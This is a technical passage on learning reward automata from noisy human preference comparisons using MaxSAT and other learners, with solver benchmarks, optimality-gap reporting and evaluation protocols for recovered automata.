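The corridor has only one symbol, so breadth-first order makes each state lead to the next. With six states, only the target of the last transition remains free, which leaves 6 of the 46,656 possible transition tables.

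The rules also require every state to be reachable. This does not change D(k), because a smaller automaton can always be enlarged by splitting a state that has at least two incoming transitions, counting the start as one. The split leaves every word's rank unchanged. In the formula that penalizes each state, the first rule should apply only to states in use, and those states should have the lowest numbers. Otherwise the formula would force the automaton to use every state.

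Ranks create another kind of duplicate that accept/reject automata don't have. With five available ranks, an automaton that distinguishes only two levels can use any of ten pairs of rank numbers. Requiring the ranks in use to start at 1 and leave no gaps removes these duplicates. This rule doesn't suit the Bradley–Terry encoding with equal steps, because the size of a gap affects the objective value there.

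### Timings from 2015 and 2016

The most detailed timings for the capped SAT encoding are about ten years old. For *BFS-based Symmetry Breaking Predicates for DFA Identification* (2015), Ulyantsev, Shalyto and Zakirzyanov generated random two-symbol automata, used them to label random strings, and flipped a fixed share of the labels. They ran each setting 100 times with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The table shows the mean time in seconds to find an automaton the same size as the original.

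| States | Strings | Noise | Breadth-first numbering | No numbering rule | Evolutionary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 1% | 20.8 | 52.5 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 300 | 2% | 107.9 | 309.2 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 70 | 1% | 4.3 | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 70 | 3% | 17.2 | 143.7 | 19.2 |
| 7 | 175 | 1% | 31.0 | 115.0 | 17.2 |
| 7 | 175 | 2% | 286.8 | timeout | 13.1 |
| 8 | 80 | 1% | 17.9 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| 8 | 80 | 2% | 163.9 | 225.3 | 19.8 |

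For seven states and 175 strings, doubling the noise made the SAT search about nine times slower, even with breadth-first numbering. The evolutionary learner did not slow down, because it only has to find an automaton within the cap, and a higher cap makes more automata acceptable. In the first trials by Ulyantsev and colleagues, it clearly outperformed the SAT search above 4% noise, so they limited the comparison to lower levels. On the larger samples, it was faster even at 1% or 2%.

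Proving that no automaton exists took longer. The next table gives the times for the earlier test, in which the search allowed one state too few.

| States allowed | Strings | Noise | Breadth-first numbering | No numbering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 1% | 11.6 | 257.1 |
| 5 | 250 | 2% | 46.4 | 1,296.7 (30% of runs finished) |
| 6 | 300 | 1% | 110.1 | timeout |
| 6 | 300 | 2% | 581.7 | timeout |
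| 7 | 350 | 1% | 995.3 (89% of runs finished) | timeout |
| 7 | 350 | 2% | timeout | timeout |

The means leave out unfinished runs, so the two entries with partial results understate the difficulty. Breadth-first numbering made the largest difference here, because a proof of impossibility has to cover every renumbered copy of each automaton that the clauses don't exclude.

It is unclear how much losing the clique slows the solver. In the 2015 results, the clique method clearly beat breadth-first numbering on clean labels. The 2016 paper reports the opposite, with breadth-first numbering taking 196 seconds on average for 13-state targets and the clique method taking 1,146.

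These timings cover much less noise than human comparisons contain. Neither table includes a run with more than seven flipped labels, while error rates between one in eight and one in three would give 25 to 67 wrong answers out of 200. Comparisons may also be easier or harder to discard than labels. Newer hardware and solvers help, but we cannot tell how much from the old figures.

### What newer measurements add

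In *It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug* (2024), Wallner, Aichernig and Burghard evaluated PMSAT-Inference, their MaxSAT learner for noisy traces, without preprocessing the data. The paper's artifact includes the algorithm, benchmark sets and scripts, so a practitioner can time it on current hardware. Gaglione and colleagues' timeouts on noisy traces show that noise can still make solving take too long, even with an optimising solver. No published benchmark appears to time a MaxSAT solver on automata learned from comparisons.

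General benchmarks can at least help users choose a solver. Justus and colleagues ran current solvers for up to an hour on each of 3,101 problems from the MaxSAT Evaluations of 2022 to 2024.

| Solver | Main method | Solved, equal weights (of 1,557) | Solved, unequal weights (of 1,544) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWrMaxSAT | core-guided, with integer programming | 1,178 | 1,137 |
| EvalMaxSAT | core-guided | 1,159 | 1,126 |
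| CASHWMaxSAT | core-guided, with integer programming | 1,145 | 1,188 |
| MaxHS, 2022 version | implicit hitting sets | 1,140 | 1,146 |
| WMaxCDCL | branch and bound | 1,118 | 1,082 |
| MaxHS, revised, with CPLEX | implicit hitting sets | 1,107 | 1,145 |
| MaxHS, revised, exact mode | implicit hitting sets | 1,051 | 1,067 |

The differences are modest, and no solver finished much more than three quarters of the problems. CASHWMaxSAT is a natural first choice for log-odds weights. *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* (Pan et al., 2025) reports that it took the top two places among exact solvers for weighted problems in the 2024 evaluation. Rankings depend on the problems, though. WMaxCDCL won the 2024 track for equal weights but came behind four other solvers on the three-year collection. Running a small part of the data through two solvers that use different methods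 is more informative than the ranking.

In a 2026 ranking by CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens, France, a version of UWrMaxSAT solved 179 of 208 problems with soft constraints, Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT solved 175, and a solver called Exact solved 160. UWrMaxSAT's median time on the problems it solved was about half a second, but its average was about a minute because a few hard problems took most of the time. Solving times may vary in the same way across automaton sizes, so a fast result at three states is a poor guide to the time at four.

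A solver can also return a wrong optimum. In *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, Paxian and Biere (2026) tested MaxSAT solvers on many generated problems and collected those that exposed errors. The 2024 evaluation made the resulting test suite mandatory, which helped cut average failure rates by more than half. In Justus and colleagues' tests, the 2022 version of MaxHS gave more than 31,000 wrong results even when the weights were small. The revised version with CPLEX gave none on those problems, but still gave wrong results when the weights added up to more than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion), because CPLEX rounds large numbers. Log-odds multiplied by 1,000 are safe, since for 200 answers with a 10% error rate they add up to only about 439,000.

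Some solvers can write a proof of optimality that a separate program checks. Paxian and Biere note that such proofs now cover core-guided and linear search with weights. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) extends them to branch and bound. Writing the proofs adds little time, but checking them can be slow. A proof covers only the formula, so it would not reveal an error in the program that generated the clauses.

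### What complexity theory still implies

Rahmani and Fu proved that learning the smallest preference automaton is NP-hard. For ordinary automata, Ulyantsev and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Pitt and Warmuth that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find an automaton whose size is within a fixed polynomial of the smallest one's. A fast heuristic may still do well on a particular dataset.

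Some lower bounds on running time, stronger than NP-hardness, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals in a clause, needs exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, so those bounds have lost their support. *Accumulating Pruning Constraints* (2026), on exact algorithms for a restricted kind of MaxSAT, cites OpenAI's preprint, *The exponential time hypothesis is false*. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and the refutation does not make existing MaxSAT solvers any faster.

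### Compact inputs and uncertain answers

Most of the formula describes the prefix tree, so a smaller tree would help at any noise level. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) replaces the tree with a three-valued automaton, whose states are labelled "accept", "reject" or "don't care". It works back from the ends of the strings and merges nodes that have the same label and the same successors.

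In one benchmark with five symbols and strings of length 10, a prefix tree shrank from 3,369,694 nodes to 747. On random strings, a variant that builds separate automata for accepted and rejected strings gave a result about a third the size of the tree. Both variants were about three times faster on average than earlier tools. With ten-state targets, the mean time was 17 seconds, compared with 51 for DFA-Inductor, one of those tools.

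These merges require trusted labels. If two accepted strings end in the same merged node and only one label is wrong, a single relaxation variable for the node would discard the correct label along with the wrong one. Giving each label its own variable requires separate nodes for the strings.

In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) encountered a related problem without noise. They look for several small automata that together reject a string if at least one of them rejects it, so different automata may reject different strings. The smallest three-valued automaton did not fit this encoding, so they keep a separate node for every rejected string and merge only the others, which still saves a lot of time.

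When the solver may discard comparisons, no two nodes of the prefix tree can merge, so the compact input is the original tree. Every branch ends in a compared word, and each compared word needs its own node so that the solver can keep or discard that word's answers separately. Two nodes higher up can merge only if the same symbols lead from both to the same successors, but then two different compared words would end at the same node.

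As an exception, two words can share an end node if their hard answers compare them with the same words and give the same results. The automaton may still put the two words in different states, so the encoding has to let a merged node occupy several states. Few datasets are likely to have enough checked answers for this to help much. Choosing questions about words with long shared prefixes is a simpler way to keep the tree small.

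### Setting time limits and reporting the gap

Before running the chosen solver on the real data, a practitioner can measure how noise affects its running time. They can use a plausible automaton to answer the same questions, reverse 5%, 10% and then 20% of the answers, and time the solver on each set. This takes little work and uses the right words, number of answers and number of states, which a general benchmark cannot match.

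A sensible approach for the real run is to give every size a short time limit first, then spend the remaining time on sizes that could still change the choice. A solver that produces usable results throughout is best for the short runs. Berg (2026) announced in *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026* that all solvers in the anytime tracks would run under every time limit, including one between 900 and 1,800 seconds that developers do not know in advance. This rewards solvers that have a good solution ready whenever they stop.

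An unfinished run should report how many answers the best automaton found discards, checked by running the words through it, and the highest lower bound the solver has proved on the number of discards. The difference is the optimality gap. If the best automaton discards 38 answers and the solver has proved that at least 31 must be discarded, the gap is 7. Running a solver that works from below in parallel with one that works from above provides both numbers, because the first may have no automaton when it stops and the second may have no useful lower bound.

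The gaps can be enough to determine the number of states even when no run finishes. The figures below are invented for an example with 200 answers and five event symbols.

| States | Discards proved necessary | Discards in the best automaton found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 61 |
| 4 | 38 | 43 |
| 5 | 29 | 40 |
| 6 | 17 | 41 |

Adding a fourth state saves at least 13 discards, since three states need at least 56 and four need at most 43. At a 20% error rate, the description-length calculation from the previous section requires a saving of about 10, so the fourth state is justified. A fifth state must save about 11 more, but the saving could be anywhere from 0 to 14. If a longer run raised the lower bound at five states from 29 to 33, the saving would be at most 10, ruling out the fifth state.

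The result in the last row is also easy to improve. Splitting a state of the five-state automaton gives a six-state automaton that still discards 40 answers, whereas the one the solver found discards 41.

In a warm start, the solver begins with earlier results. When k, the number of states, increases, splitting one state of the previous automaton gives a first solution. Many SAT solvers accept such a solution as preferred values for the variables, and the number of comparisons it discards is an upper limit on the minimum. If the states are numbered breadth-first, they must be renumbered after the split. An automaton from evolutionary search or state merging can also serve as the first solution.

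Cores carry over from larger automata to smaller ones. If no automaton with five states can satisfy a group of answers, no automaton with four can either. A practitioner who works down from larger sizes can therefore reuse every core and lower bound. Answers that form a core at four states may be satisfiable at five, so reusing that core at the larger size could exclude the right automaton.

When the person answers more questions, all the old cores at a given size remain valid, because extra answers cannot resolve an existing conflict. The old automaton also remains a possible solution, with one more discard for each new answer it violates. An incremental solver reuses information from earlier runs. IMT Atlantique's 2026 workshop list, *Accepted Papers*, includes Aperture, a solver designed to be incremental and exact and to produce good solutions early. Its developers describe it as work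 in progress, so for now most practitioners will have to save the automata and cores themselves.

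## Testing the result and comparing it with other learners

A proof of optimality shows that no automaton of the chosen size discards fewer answers, but the learned automaton may still not match the person's preference. The clearest test is a simulation in which the practitioner generates answers from a known automaton, reverses some of them, and compares the learned automaton with the known one.

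### Comparing two automata

Two reward automata are equivalent if they order every pair of event words the same way, including ties, even if their rank numbers differ. A program can check this exactly. Starting from the two initial states, it follows every symbol in both automata and lists each combination of states they can reach on the same word. Automata with k and k′ states have at most k × k′ such combinations. The automata are equivalent if, for every two combinations on the list, the first automaton orders its two states the same way as the second orders its own.

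The six-state corridor automaton that fits all six answers fails this check, because it ranks five crossings above four.

An equivalence check shows only whether two automata behave identically, so a test also needs to measure how much they differ. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, use the probability that two automata classify a random word differently. For reward automata, the natural counterpart is the probability that they order a random pair of words differently. Estimating this to within α with probability at least 1 − γ requires ln(2/γ)/(2α²) random pairs. An accuracy of two percentage points with 95% confidence requires 4,612 pairs, which is easy in simulation. The words should be long enough to reach most of the automaton. Ye and colleagues found that learning withstood noise only when the random words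 covered a relevant part of the possible words.

They also divide the distance between the true automaton and the noisy data by the distance between the true automaton and the learned one. They call this ratio the information gain, and a value above 1 means that learning removed some of the noise. One in six of the corridor answers is wrong. On long runs, the two-state automaton misorders none of the pairs that have a strict preference, while the six-state automaton misorders one in four. The six-state automaton's gain is therefore 0.67, which means it is further from the true automaton than the noisy data is.

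### Clean answers from a person

With a real person, there is no known automaton to compare the result with, and the held-out answers also contain mistakes. Asking each held-out question several times and taking the majority answer reduces these mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, the majority of five independent answers is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong 2.0% of the time. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) does this with software systems, repeating each query at least five, ten or 20 times depending on the setting. Few people would answer the same question that many times, so a practitioner can collect only a small clean set.

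A larger noisy set can supplement it. If the automaton misorders a share p of the pairs and the person errs independently at rate e, they disagree on a share p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives:

- p = (observed disagreement − e)/(1 − 2e).

If the automaton disagrees with 26% of the person's answers and the person's error rate is 20%, then p, the automaton's error rate, is 10%. With 200 answers, the standard error of this estimate is about five percentage points. The estimate is too low if the person and the automaton tend to make mistakes on the same close pairs, because matching mistakes count as agreement.

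Repeating a comparison doesn't help when a person makes the same mistake every time. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* addresses the same problem for labelled strings, where asking again returns the same wrong label. Its learner, CAPAL, decides whether two prefixes lead to the same state by measuring how often their labels disagree and comparing that frequency with an estimate of the noise rate. A practitioner can similarly ask about several different pairs of trajectories that test the same distinction, instead of repeating one pair.

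### Precision and recall of the discards

Precision is the share of discarded answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the solver discards. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are wrong and the solver discards 36, of which 30 are wrong. Precision is then 83% and recall 75%. Discarding answers at random would give a precision of about 20%.

With equal weights, precision is at least as high as recall in an optimal solution if the true automaton is among the candidates. The solver then discards no more answers than there are wrong ones, and both measures have the same numerator. If recall is higher than precision in a simulation, the search stopped too early, the automaton size is too small or one of the hard rules is false. When several optimal discard sets exist, the test should report the range of both measures.

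On real data, repeating the discarded questions gives an estimate of precision. If 65% of the new replies reverse the old ones and the error rate is 20%, the formula above gives a precision of 75%. Estimating recall also requires repeating a random sample of the questions whose answers the solver kept.

### Stability under resampling

A result that depends on a few answers should change when the sample changes. To test this, a practitioner draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and solves again, repeating this perhaps 50 times. It is useful to record the chosen number of states, how often the solver discards each answer, and how often the automata agree on a fixed list of word pairs. Comparing transition tables directly is misleading because equivalent automata can have different tables. If errors cluster by session, the program should draw whole sessions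 instead of individual answers.

For the six corridor answers and two states, the true automaton is the only optimum in 94% of such samples. It ties with the reversed automaton in about 5%. In just under 1%, the reversed automaton fits better because the sample contains the wrong answer at least four times.

Stability alone is not evidence of correctness, because if a person misunderstands the task in the same way throughout, every sample contains that misunderstanding.

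### Training an agent on the automaton

The automaton is meant to train an agent, so the last measure is how the agent behaves. The practitioner trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the recovered automaton and another on the true one, then scores both with the true automaton. *RLAF* (2025) can serve as a template for the simulation because it trains policies on trajectory comparisons that come from an automaton. Parac and colleagues also judge their learner by how its agents behave. Despite noisy event detection, these agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines, and better than a recurrent neural network that had to track the history itself.

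An agent can behave correctly even when its learned automaton is wrong. The six-state corridor automaton ranks runs of two and six crossings highest, so an agent free to choose among the six runs in the data correctly stops at the charger. If a delivery schedule later limits the agent to four or five crossings, it chooses five and stops at the far end instead. A policy test should therefore include restrictions and starting points that differ from those in training.

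### A protocol with known errors

No standard benchmark appears to exist for noisy comparisons of event words, so the protocol below combines the measures above with tests on labelled data.

1. Choose several known automata that resemble the task, with different numbers of states. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* uses 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states, though a person's preference will usually need far fewer.
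2. Let each automaton answer the questions planned for the person. Simulated questions that are better balanced than the real ones would make the test too easy.
3. Reverse answers at average rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, using each of the error patterns below.
4. Run every learner on the same data with the same time limit, including an exact SAT search for comparison.
5. Record the distance to the true automaton, whether the two are equivalent, the precision and recall of the discards, the chosen size and the remaining optimality gap.

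The run without errors matters because a learner can fail for lack of data, and failures at a 0% error rate should not count against its tolerance of noise. Even with no wrong answers, Rahmani and Fu's algorithm recovered the true automaton from only some of their samples.

At least three error patterns are worth testing. *Fault Lines*, a benchmark that corrupts 15 datasets with several kinds of label noise, criticises existing research for looking mainly at random noise. In the random pattern, every answer has the same chance of being reversed. In the close-pair pattern, that chance falls as the difference in rank grows. For example, if two thirds of the pairs are one rank apart and the rest are two ranks apart, error rates of 25% and 10% respectively follow the Bradley–Terry model and average 20%, so the results can be compared with those for random errors at 20%. In the rule-based pattern,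 some of the answers come from a second automaton that represents a misunderstanding.

For the random and close-pair patterns, the program should draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each answer, use it at every error rate, and reverse the answer if the number is below that answer's error rate. Any answer reversed at 5% is then also reversed at 10%, so differences between rates depend less on chance. Three patterns at four rates, plus one setting without errors, make 13 settings. With 50 runs per setting and a limit of one minute per run, testing one learner takes at most 11 hours, and the standard error of each recovery rate is at most about seven percentage points.

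The corridor can be used to check the test program, because there are only 64 ways to keep or reverse each of its six true answers. With two states and equal weights, MaxSAT returns the true automaton if at most two answers are wrong. If three are wrong, the true automaton ties with the reversed one, and if four or more are wrong, the reversed one is optimal. An exact search for the smallest automaton finds the true one only if every answer is correct.

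| Random error rate | Exact search finds the true automaton | MaxSAT finds it | MaxSAT has a tie | MaxSAT returns the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 90.1% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

These figures assume the practitioner knows the right number of states. With more data, MaxSAT becomes more likely to find the true automaton, while the exact search becomes less likely to. With 60 answers of the same kind and a 30% error rate, MaxSAT finds it over 99% of the time and the exact search almost never does.

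### MaxSAT on noisy execution traces

The most similar published method is PMSAT-Inference, the MaxSAT learner by Wallner, Aichernig and Burghard in *It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug*. It learns from execution traces, which are records of what a system did. The noise in these traces comes from faults such as lost messages and from environmental factors. The learner keeps determinism as a hard constraint and ignores as few observations as it can, so the observations serve as the soft clauses.

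The approach produced correct models in three industrial cases, which is good evidence that it works outside artificial examples, but three cases are too few to tell us much about how often it fails. A method that failed a third of the time would still succeed in all three about 30% of the time. The cases also don't show how accurate the approach is at a particular error rate, so a practitioner can't use them to estimate its accuracy with human answers.

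A lost message is more like a missed event in a trajectory than a wrong judgment, because the trace itself is faulty and ignoring the faulty observation removes the problem. A comparison can be wrong even when both trajectories are recorded perfectly. The study therefore supports minimising discards under hard automaton rules, but it doesn't test the clauses for ranks and comparisons.

The same research group's later code, *Active Automata Learning from Noisy Data*, includes a framework that converts learners that use fixed datasets into active learners. It could be a starting point for a MaxSAT learner that chooses its own comparisons. For tasks where the time between events matters, *TADAM* (2025) learns timed automata from noisy sequences, again without comparisons.

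### DeepDFA and gradient training

*DeepDFA* replaces the solver with a small neural network that turns into an automaton during training. The network has a matrix for each symbol, which holds the probabilities of moving between states. To read a word, it multiplies the current state probabilities by each symbol's matrix in turn, then uses the result to compute the probability that it accepts the word. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the average error on the labels, while a slowly falling temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. At the end, a program reads off the automaton and merges redundant states.

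A wrong label only adds to the average error, so the network doesn't have to fit it. The main test used the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata over two symbols, with 1% of the training labels reversed. The test strings had 90 symbols, three times as many as the longest training string. The table gives the average number of states found.

| Language | True states | DeepDFA | Extracted from a recurrent network | Exact SAT |
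|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | out of memory |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | out of memory |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | out of memory |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 107 | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | out of memory |

DeepDFA classified every test string correctly in all seven languages. Exact SAT reached 95% and 94% accuracy on the two languages it finished. A further test on language 5 varied the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%. DeepDFA stayed at 100% accuracy and learned about the right number of states with up to 15% of labels wrong.

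DeepDFA also scaled better than exact SAT. On clean labels from random automata with 20 states and three symbols, DeepDFA took 55 seconds on average, while exact SAT took 857. At 30 states, exact SAT ran out of memory, while DeepDFA took about 15 minutes and classified all the test strings correctly. The DeepDFA figures average the best five of ten runs, so a practitioner should expect to train several networks and discard the poor ones. The network also needs more states during training than the target automaton has. For a 20-state target, the best results required at least 70.

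These tests do not show that gradient training beats MaxSAT. The SAT program they used, DFA-Inductor, has to fit every label, so it failed with 1% noise, which is the problem MaxSAT relaxation is meant to solve. The tests also used labelled strings rather than comparisons, and a 15% error rate is near the low end of the range for people making comparisons.

DeepDFA could learn from comparisons if its output and loss were changed. Each state would get a score instead of a probability of acceptance, and the loss for "v over w" would be ln(1 + exp(score(w) − score(v))), the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. The learned scores would almost never be equal, so the program would have to group similar scores into ranks before merging states. No published version of DeepDFA appears to learn from comparisons this way.

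An extended version of DeepDFA accepts probabilities for each symbol instead of a definite event. When random noise made the symbols uncertain, its accuracy fell more gradually than that of exact SAT, which received only the most likely symbol at each step. The extended version therefore suits trajectories whose event detector gives uncertain output.

### A weighted automaton from human preferences

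*Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (Smith and Wang, 2025) comes closest to the intended data because it uses real people's comparisons of pairs of robot behaviours. From these comparisons, Smith and Wang learn a weighted finite automaton, which gives each word a number by multiplying a starting vector, one matrix for each symbol and a final vector. Unlike a reward automaton with k states, it can give words any number of different values. They use it to track the agent's progress through a task and give it extra reward as it advances. In a case study in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, agents learned tasks with ordered steps that they did not otherwise learn.

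Their summary of the method includes no rule for handling contradictory answers and no error rate for the participants. The result is evidence that a limited number of human comparisons can be enough to guide an agent, but not that the method tolerates wrong answers. Anyone who wants to use it on noisy answers should first test it with the protocol above.

An earlier method, *WFA-IRL* (2021), learns weighted automata from demonstrations in the same kind of grid world. Each task had 32 expert runs with a score of 1 and 128 failed random runs with a score of 0. In one version of the data, the experts sometimes chose poor actions but the scores were still correct, so it does not test learning from wrong judgments of good behaviour.

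### When a proof is worth the time

With real data, a proved optimum is mainly useful for telling whether a bad result comes from an incomplete search. If the recovered automaton does poorly on clean comparisons and the solver has proved it optimal, a longer search at the same size and with the same weights can't find one that fits the answers better, so the practitioner needs more answers, different weights or another size. Without a proof, the result may be bad because the solver hasn't found the best-fitting automaton.

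In simulation, the true automaton is known, so it can be used to find out why a learner returned the wrong one, even without a proof of optimality. If the true automaton violates fewer answers than the returned automaton, the search failed. If it violates at least as many and the two are not equivalent, the answers were not enough to identify the true automaton. Simulation is therefore a fair way to compare a solver with learners that do not prove optimality.

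MaxSAT is the better choice for a few hundred answers and an automaton of perhaps two to six states, especially if the practitioner wants a list of suspect answers or has firm rules to impose. Heuristic and neural learners are better when the target has 20 or more states, when the gap stays wide after hours of solving, or when events are uncertain. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) compares its heuristic tool, SCARLET, directly with a MaxSAT learner, though on labelled traces and temporal-logic formulas. SCARLET was faster on 256 samples at noise thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. The evolutionary learner's speed at higher noise levels also favours heuristic search.

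The two approaches can also be combined. A neural or heuristic automaton can provide a first solution and also narrow the solver's search. Suppose it has ten states and five symbols, and therefore 50 transitions. The practitioner can keep the 40 transitions from eight of the states unchanged and let MaxSAT choose the other ten transitions and all the ranks. This reduces the number of possible transition tables from 10^50 to 10^10. Repeating this for each of the 45 pairs of states often takes less time than one full search. Each search finds the best automaton that differs from the current one only in its ranks and the transitions from those two states, so a better automaton may still exist even if none of the 45 searches finds an improvement.

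### When the mistake is itself a rule

MaxSAT removes wrong comparisons that a small automaton can't fit. Errors caused by a misread instruction often do fit a small automaton, so the solver may keep them.

In one example task, an agent should bring coffee to the office, and breaking a decoration at any time spoils the run. The true automaton has four states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, delivered and spoiled. One person believes that decorations matter only before the agent picks up the coffee. The automaton for that belief also has four states and differs in one transition, where breaking a decoration while carrying coffee leaves the state unchanged instead of spoiling the run. If the person compares trajectories consistently with this belief, the wrong automaton fits every answer and the discard count is zero. The wrong answers may be only a tenth of the total, but they include all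 the evidence about that transition.

More answers average out random errors, but they make the learner more likely to fit a systematic misunderstanding. If fitting it requires an extra state, the size penalty discourages it, but has less effect as data accumulate. In the earlier description-length example, a sixth state had to save about 12 discards. A misunderstanding that affects 6% of the answers reaches that number at 200 answers, and one that affects 2% reaches it at 600.

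Ye and colleagues compared random and rule-based label errors in experiments on several hundred random automata. Their learner was a version of L*, which cannot discard labels. When the labels were wrong at random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the true one than the noisy labels were. When the errors followed a rule based on a machine that counts symbols, the learned automaton was closer to the noisy source than to the true automaton. They explain that rule-based errors form a pattern an automaton can reproduce, whereas random errors do not. The experiments used labels and no MaxSAT, but the explanation applies to any learner that prefers small automata.

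The protocol uses rule-based errors to test whether the learner reproduces a misunderstanding behind the wrong comparisons. The test should record the recovered automaton's distance from the true automaton and from the automaton that encodes the misunderstanding. If the recovered automaton is closer to the one that encodes the misunderstanding, the learner has reproduced the mistake.

When several people answer, the number of answers the solver discards from each person can reveal a misunderstanding. If it discards about 10 of 50 answers from most people but 30 of 50 from one person, that person probably read the instructions differently. This check fails if most people share the misunderstanding, because the solver then discards the answers of those who understood the task.

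It is safer to fit a separate automaton to each person's answers, if there are enough, and run the equivalence check on the automata. If the check explores shorter words first, it also finds a pair of short words that two automata order differently. In the office, that could be "coffee, decoration, office" and a run in which nothing happens. The practitioner can show both people the two recordings and ask each for a reason. With only one person, the recordings to discuss are those the automaton ranks highest and lowest, and at least one run for every transition, since a wrong transition may not affect the highest or lowest run.
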